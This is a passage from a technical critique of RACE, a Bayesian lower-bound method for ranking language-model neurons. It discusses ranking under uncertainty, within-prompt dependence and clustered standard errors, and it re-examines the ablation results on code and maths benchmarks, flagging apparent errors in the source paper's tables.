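Ranking by a lower limit favours neurons whose means are certainly large, which are not always the neurons most likely to have the largest means. Suppose one neuron has an estimated mean of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has 1.3 with a standard error of 0.5. Their normal 95% lower limits are 0.84 and 0.48, so the first neuron ranks higher. But if only neurons with true means above 1.2 belong in the top group, the first has about a 2% chance of belonging and the second about 58%, assuming flat priors.

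Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, study this problem for any set of units measured with unequal precision. Ranking by raw estimates puts too many imprecise units at the top, because chance can easily push them there. Ranking by p-value has the opposite bias and puts too many precise ones there. Ranking by posterior mean shares this second bias to a lesser degree. Their alternative, the r-value, aims for the greatest expected overlap between the reported top list and the true one, whatever the length of the list:

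1. For each possible list length, such as the top 1% or top 5%, find the true value that a unit must exceed to belong.
2. Calculate each unit's posterior probability of exceeding it.
3. Sort the units by this probability.
4. Give each unit the smallest percentage for which it makes the list.

When units are ranked by a lower limit, the most precise units need the smallest estimates to make the list, and the estimate needed rises with the standard error. In the model that Henderson and Newton solve exactly, however, the best rule for a short list requires a higher estimate from extremely precise units than from slightly less precise ones. If a very precise estimate is just below the cut-off, the true value is almost certainly below it too, whereas with a less precise estimate there is some chance that the true value is above it.

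In their basketball example, from the 2013–14 NBA season, 13 of 461 players made all their free throws, but those 13 had a median of only 4 attempts. The sports broadcaster ESPN avoided such cases by requiring at least 125 successful throws, which also excluded Ray Allen, who had made 105 of 116. By the end of December, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. He ranked second by r-value and 12th by posterior mean, and he finished the season with the highest percentage among players who met ESPN's requirement.

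RACE has a different aim, because Wang and colleagues want contributions to be steady as well as large. They treat a neuron's variance as part of what they want to measure, while Henderson and Newton treat it as measurement error to correct for. But RACE's margin depends on the standard error, so its preference for steady neurons weakens as the recording grows.

The two methods also shrink means differently. In RACE, the prior for a neuron's mean is wider if the neuron varies more, so all five means shrink by one ninth. The normal model in *Making the cut* uses the same prior spread for every true mean, so less precise estimates shrink more. With a spread of 1 around zero, A's mean would shrink from 1.0 to 0.997 and C's from 1.5 to 0.46. Sorting by posterior mean would then put A ahead of C even without subtracting a margin.

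Henderson and Newton estimate that common distribution from all the units. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, which compares six methods for estimating the uncertainty of neural-network predictions. They train each method on 50 random subsets of the data, estimate a common distribution for the methods' true scores, and calculate the probability that one method is better than another. With 200 training examples from a dataset on concrete strength, the probability that one leading method beat another was 0.450, so the data didn't clearly favour either. A list of RACE scores doesn't include these probabilities for pairs of neurons, and two neighbours on the list may be just as hard to tell apart.

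Zhan and colleagues' model also includes a term for each training subset, because an unusually easy or hard subset affects all six methods. Neurons have a similar shared effect, since a token with a large module output tends to enlarge many neurons' contributions at once. RACE treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for this effect, but it avoids the repeated simulation that the richer model requires. With RACE, Wang and colleagues recorded and scored all 497,664 attention and MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B on the 378 MBPP+ problems in just under ten minutes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

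## When does the lower bound give a different list from the plain mean?

In the five-neuron example, RACE's lower bound ranks A first and gives C a score of zero, while the plain mean ranks C first. But the example has only eight observations per neuron, and the margin that RACE subtracts from the mean shrinks as the recording grows. With the 98,560 observations in the code recording, the bound should order neurons almost exactly as the mean does.

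### How fast the margin shrinks

With the default prior, the squared scale from the previous section is

scale² = (2 + SS + nm²/(n + 1)) / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

For a long recording, this simplifies:

1. SS is (n − 1)s², where s is the neuron's standard deviation, so it is close to ns².
2. The term with m² is close to m², which is small next to 2 for most neurons.
3. The denominator is close to n², and t is close to 1.645, its value for a normal distribution.

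The margin is therefore about

1.645 × √( s²/n + 2/n² )

The term s²/n comes from the neuron's own variation, and 2/n² comes from the prior. The two terms are equal when s = √(2/n), which is 0.5 for eight observations and 0.0045 for 98,560.

If a neuron's standard deviation is well above that value, its margin is about 1.645 × s/√n, which is 0.0052 standard deviations for the code recording. Two neurons then swap places only if the gap between their means is smaller than 0.0052 times the difference between their standard deviations. If a neuron has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, its lower bound is 2.6% below its mean, so it can fall behind only neurons with slightly lower means. At a ratio of 0.02, the lower bound is 26% below the mean, and the neuron can fall further.

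If all the standard deviations are well below √(2/n), the prior sets the margin, and the lower bound subtracts about the same amount, 2.33/n, from every mean. Subtracting the same amount from every mean doesn't change their order. With eight observations, dividing all the contributions in the example by 1,000 changes the order before the cut at zero to C, A, D, B, E, the same as for the plain mean. After the cut, all five neurons score zero, so the lower bound no longer ranks them.

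The two rules therefore give different lists only when the neurons' own variation sets the margins and the recording is short enough for those margins to affect the ranking. For A and C, the rules soon agree on the order as observations are added. The table keeps the two neurons' means and standard deviations fixed and changes only the number of observations.

| Observations | A's score | C's score |
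|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| 80,000 | 0.999 | 1.475 |

C overtakes A at about 180 observations, fewer than the number of tokens in an average answer to an MBPP+ problem. At 80,000 observations, the order is C, A, D, with B and E at zero.

### Uncertainty about the mean and variation around it

Wang and colleagues look for a small variance as well as a large mean to exclude neurons whose mean is high because of a few outliers. C is such a neuron, but it comes first in a long recording even though its variance is still 18. This is because RACE's margin measures how uncertain the mean is, and 80,000 observations leave little doubt that C's mean is about 1.5.

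Wang and colleagues write that uncertainty about the mean shrinks with more data when the evidence remains stable. It also shrinks when the evidence is unstable, as long as the observations are independent draws with a finite variance. For C, βₙ and αₙ both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio settles near 18, and dividing that ratio by the growing λₙ makes the scale shrink.

The model estimates the variance, with posterior expected value βₙ/(αₙ − 1). This is 16.3 for C and 0.38 for A after eight observations, and close to 18 and 0.026 after 80,000. But the variance enters the score only after it is divided by roughly n.

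To reward steadiness in recordings of any length, a ranking rule can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead:

predictive bound = m − t × s

If a neuron's contributions are normally distributed and the recording is long, the next contribution exceeds this bound with 95% probability. With t = 1.645, the bounds are 0.74 for A, 0.009 for D, −2.26 for E, −5.28 for B and −5.48 for C. In a short recording, t is larger and s is multiplied by √(1 + 1/n), but A still comes first, with a bound of 0.68 after eight observations.

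The predictive bound is strict, because it is positive only when a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1.645. A neuron that contributes either a fixed positive amount or nothing must contribute at more than 73% of observations to meet that threshold. A neuron that acts only when the model closes a bracket would have a negative bound, even if the model could not write valid code without it. A completely inactive neuron, with a bound of zero, would rank above B, C and E. The rule therefore also needs a minimum mean, and it suits only searches for neurons that contribute at almost every observation.

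The predictive bound also depends more on the assumption that activations follow a bell curve, because it describes single observations rather than an average. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found distributions close to normal in GPT-2 on five text-classification datasets. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve, was between 3.0 and 3.9. However, their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP channels. They also counted a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution stayed within 0.1 of the normal one, so up to 15% of its values could fall below a bound that is meant to have 5% below it.

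MLP neurons may have heavier tails, because a gated activation is a product of two numbers. The product of two independent, normally distributed numbers with means of zero has a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Using the 5th percentile of the recorded values as the lower bound would avoid assuming normality. In a long recording with the example's values in the same proportions, the 5th percentile is 0.8 for A and 0 for C.

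A rule could subtract a smaller fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and any multiple above 0.12 would keep A ahead of C. RACE's multiple is about 1.645/√n, so C overtakes A when the multiple falls below 0.12, at about 180 observations.

### Tokens from the same answer are not independent

So far, each token has counted as a separate piece of evidence, but the 98,560 observations come from only 378 answers. The tokens in an answer share a problem, a set of variable names and a style, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

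A word may also occur several times in some texts and not at all in others, as Mildenberger (2023) points out in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*. If a neuron responds to such a word, its contributions will be concentrated in the same texts.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured dependence between positions in two language models. They reconstructed the activation vector at one token from the vectors at the previous 500 tokens, which explained up to 80% of its variance. Part of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,500-dimensional space would capture about 20% of a vector. The result is for whole vectors, so it doesn't give the correlation for any single neuron.

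Survey statisticians calculate the cost of such dependence with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations, and its square root gives the factor by which the standard error grows. If ρ is 0.1 for the MBPP+ recording:

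1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 260 = 27.
2. The effective number of observations is 98,560/27, or about 3,650.
3. The standard error is √27 = 5.2 times larger than the ordinary formula gives.

This assumes answers of equal length and the same correlation between any two tokens in an answer. The results for other correlations are:

| Within-prompt correlation | Effective observations | Factor for the standard error |
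|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98,560 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 27,400 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3,650 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 1,250 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 378 | 16.1 |

Longer answers add few effective observations. With a correlation of 0.1, even infinitely long answers to the 378 prompts would be worth only 3,780 independent observations. The MATH-500 recording has seven times as many tokens as the MBPP+ recording, but its 500 prompts would give only 4,970 effective observations, about a third more.

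A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme for language-model data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) studied a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the repeated problems made the standard error of a model's average score 1.88 times larger, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times larger. These correlations are between scores, and activations may behave differently.

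Correcting for dependence doesn't solve the problem with C. Even if every answer counted as one observation, C's lower limit without a prior would be 1.14, above A's 0.99. But the correction can change the order of other neurons, as it can for the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose neuron F contributes 1 at all four tokens of one answer and 3 at all four tokens of another, while neuron G alternates between 1 and 3 in both answers. Both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.07, so RACE gives them the same score. Yet with different prompts, F's average would probably change a lot and G's only a little.

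### The same mistake in biology

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with two simulated rats from a population with a mean of 50, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which wrongly excludes 50. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, because a sample of two rats leaves the population mean very uncertain. Lazic checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the mistake in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may also contain it but gave too little detail to tell.

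The mistake became more serious when geneticists began to measure thousands of cells from each person or animal. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, simulated two groups of five individuals with no real difference between the groups. A popular method that treats cells as independent should have reported a difference in 5% of tests, but reported one in 56% with 50 cells per individual and in 86% with 500. Testing 40 individuals per group didn't help. Methods that ignored the grouping still kept some of the true order of the genes, so a ranking can be useful even when the significance tests behind it can't be trusted.

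Rankings do get worse, though. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets with reference measurements of the same cell populations. The six best methods all combined the cells from each biological replicate, such as an animal, before testing for differences. When the researchers combined random groups of cells instead, these methods lost their advantage.

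In simulations with no real differences, methods that compared single cells wrongly reported hundreds of genes as different, mainly those that varied most between replicates. Adding cells increased these false positives, while adding replicates reduced them. In neuron rankings, tokens correspond to cells and prompts to replicates, so a bunched neuron like F is most likely to get too small a margin.

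### Calculating the margin from prompts

The simplest remedy is to average each neuron's contributions within each prompt and treat the 378 averages as the data. Miller recommends the same for repeated answers to a question. This averaging gives every prompt equal weight, whereas RACE's average gives long answers more weight. Using the averages in RACE's formulas would also require changing the prior, because with n = 378 and the default settings the margin is at least 0.006. The neuron in the earlier example, with an average contribution of 0.005, would therefore score zero however steady its contributions were.

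Clustered standard errors keep the original mean, in which every token counts equally. For one neuron, the calculation is:

1. Subtract the neuron's overall mean from each contribution.
2. Add up these deviations within each prompt.
3. Square the sum for each prompt and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by n.

F's deviations add up to −4 in one answer and 4 in the other, so its clustered standard error is √32/8 = 0.71. G's deviations cancel within each answer, so its clustered standard error is zero. The ordinary standard error is 0.38 for both neurons, so only the clustered version distinguishes them, though two prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. Computing the clustered standard error takes little memory, because a program can update a few running totals per neuron at the end of each answer instead of storing every contribution.

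A researcher can also resample prompts by drawing 378 at random with replacement, keeping all the tokens of each, and recalculating every neuron's mean. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the 5th percentile of a neuron's means is an approximate lower limit. One of the methods in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* resamples whole texts for the same reason. Storing one sum per neuron and prompt takes about 750 MB for Qwen3-4B. The same resamples also show how often each neuron reaches the top 1%.

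Mixed models are a more elaborate option that estimates the variation between groups and within groups together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that clustered standard errors are a special case of such a model under certain conditions. In simulations by Zimmerman and colleagues, mixed models detected real differences slightly better than averaging did, and the advantage was clearer when some individuals had many more cells than others. But in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) reran that comparison after correcting what they saw as flaws, and found that combining each individual's cells worked better. For hundreds of thousands of neurons, averaging by prompt is the obvious place to start.

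None of these remedies works well with very few prompts. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups when data are scarce. RACE's model is Bayesian but has no groups, so it doesn't offer this protection.

### What RACE's tests show

Wang and colleagues compare their score with the plain mean using different numbers of MBPP+ problems. For each number, they rank the neurons by each rule, discard those that also rank highly on general text, suppress the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer and calculate a selectivity index. The index is the logarithm of the average relative loss of accuracy on code, divided by the average loss on other subjects plus 0.01. For both rules, the index fluctuates at small and medium sample sizes and is highest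 with all 378 problems.

They say RACE's margin helps when data are scarce. This is plausible because ten problems give only about 2,600 tokens, which makes the margin about 0.03 standard deviations, six times the margin in the full recording. But the curves rise and fall as data are added, so they are weak evidence that the rules differ.

With all 378 problems, the two lists should be nearly the same, yet the index is 2.65 for RACE and 2.26 for the plain mean. Recalculating the index from the published accuracies shows that the whole gap comes from AMC, a set of 134 competition maths questions. Accuracy on AMC fell from 87.3% to 75.1% under RACE and to 63.4% under the mean. If it had fallen only to 75.1% under the mean, the mean's index would have been 2.67. On code, the two lists reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, from 82.3% on MBPP+ to 3.2% under RACE and 5.8% under the mean.

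When Wang and colleagues suppressed five attention neurons per layer without first discarding any, accuracy on MBPP+ fell to 55.0% under RACE but only to 78.3% under the mean. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a margin of 0.005 standard deviations should rarely change the top five. The gap is also too large to blame on random variation in the model's answers. Perhaps a few neurons near the cutoff have very large effects. Or Wang and colleagues may have calculated the mean differently from the printed formula. Their description of the procedure mentions averaging positive contributions, although this may apply only to the gradient-based methods. The paper doesn't report how much the two lists overlap, which would help to decide between these explanations.

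The tests of the prior fit the formula better. The top 1% overlapped by at least 0.98 across very different settings. In the full recording, raising β₀ from 1 to 1,000 adds only about 0.02 to each neuron's estimated variance, and the whole margin is tiny anyway. The plain mean, which has no prior, would be even more stable, so this stability is weak evidence that the Bayesian calculation improves the list.

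With ten prompts, the share of positive scores fell from 81.75% to 62.24% when γ was lowered from 0.05 to 0.001, which gives a rare hint of how much real neurons vary. If those prompts produced answers of average length and the prior had little effect, a neuron needed a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.032 to pass the looser test and 0.061 to pass the stricter one. About a fifth of all neurons would then lie between these values, far below the 1.645 required for a positive predictive bound. If the within-prompt correlation were 0.1, the looser test should have required a ratio of about 0.17, so the 95% probability would be too high for many of the positive scores.

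Wang and colleagues also tried recording only the first token of each answer, which reduced the number of observations from 98,560 to 378. Suppressing the neurons chosen this way left accuracy on MBPP+ at 70.37%, compared with 3.17% for the neurons chosen from all tokens. On HumanEval+, another code benchmark, accuracy was 76.83% and 1.22%, respectively. They conclude that the number of observations is critical.

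But the test also changes the kind of observation. The sample answers in the paper open with the marker for a Python code block, so the first token probably reflects how the model starts an answer and very little about how it writes loops or conditions. The full recording has 261 times as many tokens, but with a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 it is worth about 3,650 independent observations, roughly ten times as many as the first tokens provide. Recording one randomly chosen token from each answer would keep the number of observations at 378 and show how much of the difference comes from using only first tokens.

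## Which rankings pick neurons whose removal changes behaviour?

If the neurons at the top of a ranking are responsible for a skill, removing them should damage that skill more than others. Wang and colleagues test this by suppressing the top-ranked neurons. Among the MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B, those ranked highest by mean absolute activation, the empirical mean or RACE's lower bound matter for code, but those ranked highest by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) don't.

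### How the tests work

Wang and colleagues test Qwen3-4B (36 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and OLMo-3.1-32B (64 layers). For code, they rank neurons on MBPP+ and also check the effect on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems not used in the ranking. For maths, they rank on MATH-500 and also test on AMC. They measure damage to general ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux (5,700 questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (198 hard science questions). They also count maths as a general ability when the target is code, and vice versa.

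Every rule selects the same number of neurons in each layer so that late layers, which have larger contributions, don't dominate the list. But this also forces the rule to pick neurons in layers that may have little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues don't try dividing each contribution by the length of its module's output, which would put the layers on a common scale and allow a single list.

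The unfiltered list, one of two kinds used, takes the top five neurons in each layer, a total of 180 of Qwen3-4B's roughly 350,000 MLP neurons. Removing ten or more per layer made the model's writing break down altogether.

The filtered list leaves out neurons that also rank highly on general text:

1. Rank the neurons on the target, such as MBPP+.
2. Rank them again, by the same rule, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
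3. Go down the target list and skip every neuron near the top of the Wikipedia list.
4. Stop after selecting 1% of the layer, or about 97 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B.

The paper doesn't say how many of the top Wikipedia neurons the filter excludes.

A filter of this kind is needed because some units are essential to everything a model does. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, add random noise to a model's input, rank units by how much their activations change, and set them to zero, starting with the most changed, until perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rises tenfold. Between 3 and 45 units were enough in each of 21 models, and three models of about 70 billion parameters then scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Most of these units belong to the MLP's last weight matrix, so they are probably coordinates of the module's output, not neurons in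 the sense of single channels. Still, the result shows why a collapse on code by itself is weak evidence that the suppressed neurons are specific to code.

### Five neurons per layer

The table shows accuracy in per cent after suppressing the top five MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, ranked on MBPP+ without the filter. The last column is an index of how far the damage is confined to code.

| Ranking rule | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC | MMLU-Redux | GPQA | Index |
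|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 82.28 | 83.54 | 94.40 | 87.31 | 81.37 | 45.45 | – |
| Mean absolute activation | 81.75 | 3.66 | 93.42 | 81.34 | 81.18 | 41.47 | 2.22 |
| Empirical mean | 75.13 | 0.00 | 89.86 | 87.31 | 81.33 | 43.43 | 2.79 |
| SNR | 80.95 | 86.59 | 93.62 | 82.09 | 81.23 | 45.96 | 0.00 |
| Lower bound | 74.34 | 0.00 | 92.80 | 82.83 | 81.79 | 44.95 | 2.91 |
| Negative score | 75.13 | 85.37 | 91.81 | 84.33 | 81.58 | 45.96 | 0.54 |

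Removing the neurons ranked highest by either the lower bound or the empirical mean makes the model fail every HumanEval+ problem. When the ranking uses mean absolute activation, the model still solves six. (This is RACE's "Act. Mean" control, assuming that it averages absolute values.) Removing the neurons with the highest SNR makes no visible difference, probably because their contributions are tiny, like neuron D's.

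With the lower bound's neurons removed, Qwen3-4B solves none of the HumanEval+ problems but still solves 281 of the 378 on MBPP+, the benchmark used to rank the neurons, so it hasn't lost the ability to program. The evaluator may be rejecting every HumanEval+ answer because of a formatting error, such as a missing part of the function, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't show any of these answers.

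There is no control that removes randomly chosen neurons. The SNR list partly makes up for this, since removing its neurons shows that removing five neurons per layer doesn't always damage the model. But these neurons probably contribute less than average, so they are a weak control.

### The specificity index

The index in the last column is the selectivity index from the previous section, which Wang and colleagues call the Intervention Specificity Index:

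index = max(0, log(T / (G + 0.01)))

T is the average relative drop on the two target benchmarks, and G is the average on the others. A relative drop is the lost accuracy divided by the original accuracy, and a gain counts as zero. The logarithm is natural, and the constant 0.01 prevents division by zero.

For the lower bound, the calculation is:

1. MBPP+ drops by 7.94/82.28 = 0.097 and HumanEval+ by 1, so T = 0.548.
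2. MATH-500 drops by 0.017, AMC by 0.051 and GPQA by 0.011, while MMLU-Redux doesn't drop, so G = 0.020.
3. The index is log(0.548/0.030) = 2.91.

For the empirical mean, T is 0.543 and G is 0.023, which gives 2.79. Removing the neurons on either list therefore does almost the same damage to code, and the small difference in the index comes from G. That difference could be due to chance. The model answered 89 GPQA questions correctly under the lower bound and 86 under the mean, and three more correct answers would have raised the mean's index to 3.08, above the lower bound's.

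The index is also a poor measure of how much damage removing the listed neurons does. Removing the neurons picked by AttnLRP, one of the gradient-based baselines, lowers MBPP+ by 7 points, leaves HumanEval+ unchanged and barely affects the other benchmarks, which gives AttnLRP an index of 1.15.

Wang and colleagues report no error bars. A rough one is easy to calculate from the formula that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give for the standard error of a benchmark score:

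standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

Here p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. For the intact Qwen3-4B, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on MMLU-Redux, 1.0 on MATH-500, 2.0 on MBPP+, 2.9 on both HumanEval+ and AMC, and 3.5 on GPQA. A shift of one standard error on GPQA alone changes G by 0.019, about as much as the whole general drop under the lower bound.

The formula fails at the extremes, because a score of 0 gets a standard error of 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this. For 0 correct answers out of 164 it runs from 0% to 2.3%, and for 6 out of 164 from 1.7% to 7.8%. These intervals overlap, so the benchmark can't firmly distinguish mean absolute activation from the other two rules, although all three clearly differ from SNR.

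Averaging over three runs reduces the noise less than one would expect. Wang and colleagues describe all the scores as averages of three runs with randomly sampled answers. Yet all 30 code scores from the five-neuron tests on MLP and attention neurons, including the baseline, correspond to whole numbers of solved problems. An average of three different runs would often include a fraction of a problem. Either the runs gave identical results, perhaps because they used the same random seed, or these scores come from one run. In both cases, we can't tell from the averages how much the results vary.

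### Skipping neurons that also matter for general text

With the filter, suppressing 1% of the MLP neurons in each layer almost eliminates Qwen3-4B's ability to solve either kind of code problem.

| Ranking rule, filtered | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 82.28 | 83.54 | 94.40 | 87.31 | – |
| Mean absolute activation | 11.38 | 12.21 | 88.73 | 72.09 | 2.22 |
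| Empirical mean | 5.82 | 2.44 | 86.44 | 63.43 | 2.26 |
| SNR | 83.33 | 84.76 | 93.83 | 69.40 | 0.00 |
| Lower bound | 3.17 | 1.22 | 85.41 | 75.11 | 2.65 |
| Negative score | 68.25 | 84.76 | 93.23 | 81.34 | 1.04 |

With the neurons picked by the lower bound removed, the model solves only 12 MBPP+ problems and 2 HumanEval+ problems. With those picked by the mean removed, it solves 22 and 4. Scores on MMLU-Redux and GPQA don't fall in either case, so the model can still answer general questions. It loses some ability in maths, notably on AMC, which accounts for the gap between the two indices.

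This is better evidence for code neurons than the unfiltered test. Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity after suppressing the lower bound's neurons:

| List | MBPP+ | MATH-500 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, five per layer, unfiltered | +264% | +170% | +741% |
| Code, 1% per layer, filtered | +77% | +24% | +3% |
| Maths, five per layer, unfiltered | +17% | +35% | +59% |
| Maths, 1% per layer, filtered | +25% | +129% | +3% |

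Without the filter, removing the supposed code neurons harms the prediction of Wikipedia text more than the prediction of code, and the maths neurons show the same pattern. The specificity index does not detect this because its general benchmarks are exams with short or well-defined answers. A model can get much worse at predicting ordinary prose and still choose the right letter on MMLU-Redux.

A test that suppresses fewer neurons supports the same conclusion. Suppressing the top 0.1% of the filtered code list, about ten neurons per layer, leaves the HumanEval+ score at 82.93, but suppressing half as many from the unfiltered list reduces it to zero. So the filter must exclude the neurons that cause this collapse, and these neurons also rank highly on Wikipedia articles.

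As the filtered budget grows from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy falls steadily:

| Share of each layer removed | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.28 | 83.54 |
| 0.10% | 75.93 | 82.93 |
| 0.25% | 64.29 | 75.61 |
| 0.50% | 59.26 | 40.24 |
| 0.75% | 33.86 | 23.17 |
| 1.00% | 3.17 | 1.22 |

A steady decline suggests that the ability is spread over many neurons rather than concentrated in a few essential ones like those Qin and colleagues found. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of general text. With 10,000 web pages from the FineWeb corpus in place of Wikipedia, MBPP+ falls to 3.70 and HumanEval+ to 2.44, and no other benchmark changes by more than about three points.

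The filter can also work for much narrower targets. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on 1,000 Python statements that contain comprehensions, a compact way to build one list from another. After they suppressed ten filtered neurons per layer, the number of answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16 on MBPP+ and from 36 to 14 on HumanEval+. When they used the general code list instead, the numbers fell only to 44 and 33.

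The paper interprets this as steering, because most of the answers that still used comprehensions were correct. But that measure leaves out the answers in which the comprehension disappeared. Two of the five failures the paper prints contain a mangled comprehension, such as one that squares a single undefined number instead of every number in the list. Some of the decline may therefore come from damage to the model's ability to write comprehensions, not from a switch to another style. The experiment also ranks neurons only by the lower bound, so it can't show whether a simpler ranking would have done as well.

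### Maths, and the neurons that oppose their module

The differences between the rules are clearer in the maths lists for Qwen3-4B. These lists also make it less clear how to treat neurons like E, which oppose their module's output. RACE ranks such neurons only by its negative score.

| List | Ranking rule | MATH-500 | AMC | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No suppression | 94.40 | 87.31 | 82.28 | 83.54 | – |
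| Five per layer, unfiltered | Mean absolute activation | 92.00 | 80.60 | 78.57 | 71.95 | 0.00 |
| | Empirical mean | 57.40 | 35.08 | 78.31 | 85.37 | 2.47 |
| | SNR | 93.80 | 80.60 | 71.96 | 83.54 | 0.00 |
| | Lower bound | 63.60 | 29.11 | 79.89 | 85.98 | 2.93 |
| | Negative score | 56.00 | 35.07 | 79.63 | 85.37 | 2.31 |
| 1% per layer, filtered | Mean absolute activation | 58.40 | 47.76 | 65.61 | 48.17 | 0.75 |
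| | Empirical mean | 27.20 | 12.69 | 61.64 | 55.49 | 1.36 |
| | SNR | 95.00 | 86.57 | 74.07 | 82.93 | 0.00 |
| | Lower bound | 29.00 | 11.94 | 70.20 | 67.49 | 1.76 |
| | Negative score | 95.60 | 85.08 | 80.69 | 85.98 | 0.00 |

Mean absolute activation does much worse on maths than on code. Removing the neurons on its unfiltered list hardly lowers MATH-500 accuracy, and lowers accuracy more on HumanEval+ than on either maths benchmark. Taking the output vector into account therefore matters for maths. Whether one then uses the mean or the lower bound matters less. Without the filter, the mean lowers accuracy more on MATH-500 and the lower bound lowers it more on AMC, but with the filter the two are nearly equal on both benchmarks.

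On the filtered maths list, suppressing the 97 most reliably negative neurons in each layer does no harm, with MATH-500 at 95.60 against a baseline of 94.40. Without the filter, suppressing only five such neurons per layer lowers MATH-500 to 56.00, which is more damage than suppressing the lower bound's neurons causes. The filtered result alone therefore doesn't seem to justify ignoring reliably negative neurons.

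If the unfiltered figure is correct, negative neurons can't be ignored. The filter must have left out the ones whose removal does harm, because removing the neurons on the larger filtered list has no effect. So those harmful neurons presumably also oppose their modules on Wikipedia text. RACE's main score would have discarded them before any filtering.

But the figure may be an error. The row for the negative score almost repeats the row for the empirical mean. Both leave 47 AMC questions and the same number of HumanEval+ problems correct, and their MATH-500 scores differ by only 1.4 points. The two lists can't share a neuron, since one contains neurons with large positive means and the other only neurons with negative means. Removing two separate groups could happen to do nearly the same damage, but someone may also have run the wrong list or copied part of a row.

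On code, removing the neurons on the filtered negative list lowers MBPP+ from 82.28 to 68.25, a drop of 53 problems, although HumanEval+ doesn't fall. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Wang and colleagues removed 50 filtered neurons per layer, removing negative MLP neurons made no clear difference to maths, with MATH-500 going from 50.40 to 51.00 and AMC from 24.63 to 23.14. Removing the neurons chosen by the lower bound reduced those scores to 8.80 and 2.24. So positive neurons generally matter more for the target skill, but the drop on MBPP+ shows that negative ones can matter too.

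### The larger gap on OLMo-3.1-32B

For OLMo-3.1-32B, Wang and colleagues test filtered maths lists containing 1% or 5% of the MLP neurons in each layer (about 276 or 1,382 per layer).

| Ranking rule | MATH-500, 1% | MATH-500, 5% | AMC, 1% | AMC, 5% | MMLU-Redux, 5% | Index, 1% | Index, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 86.40 | 86.40 | 79.85 | 79.85 | 84.70 | – | – |
| Mean absolute activation | 63.87 | 14.71 | 21.64 | 10.45 | 75.65 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
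| Empirical mean | 73.95 | 21.43 | 25.37 | 13.43 | 73.46 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| SNR | 76.89 | 44.54 | 23.88 | 18.66 | 46.21 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound | 56.80 | 6.72 | 14.18 | 7.46 | 77.79 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| Negative score | 92.40 | 97.48 | 79.85 | 79.85 | 85.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The MATH-500 columns apparently mix two sets of problems. Levels 1 to 3 of the benchmark's five difficulty levels contain 238 problems. Eight of the ten scores after suppression match a whole number of correct answers out of 238, such as 35/238 = 14.71%, which would almost never happen by chance. The baseline of 86.40 and the lower bound's 56.80 fit 500 problems.

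If so, the MATH-500 comparison at 1% is unfair, because the lower bound's score includes the hard problems and the mean's score doesn't. That would also explain how removing neurons could raise accuracy to 97.48. At 5%, the comparison between the lower bound and the mean still holds, since both scores fit the easier set, with 16 correct answers against 51.

That gap of 14.7 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since its standard error is about 3.1 if the two scores are treated as independent. The MMLU-Redux score also stays 4.3 points higher under the lower bound, with a standard error of 0.8, so removing the neurons that the lower bound picks damages maths more and general knowledge less.

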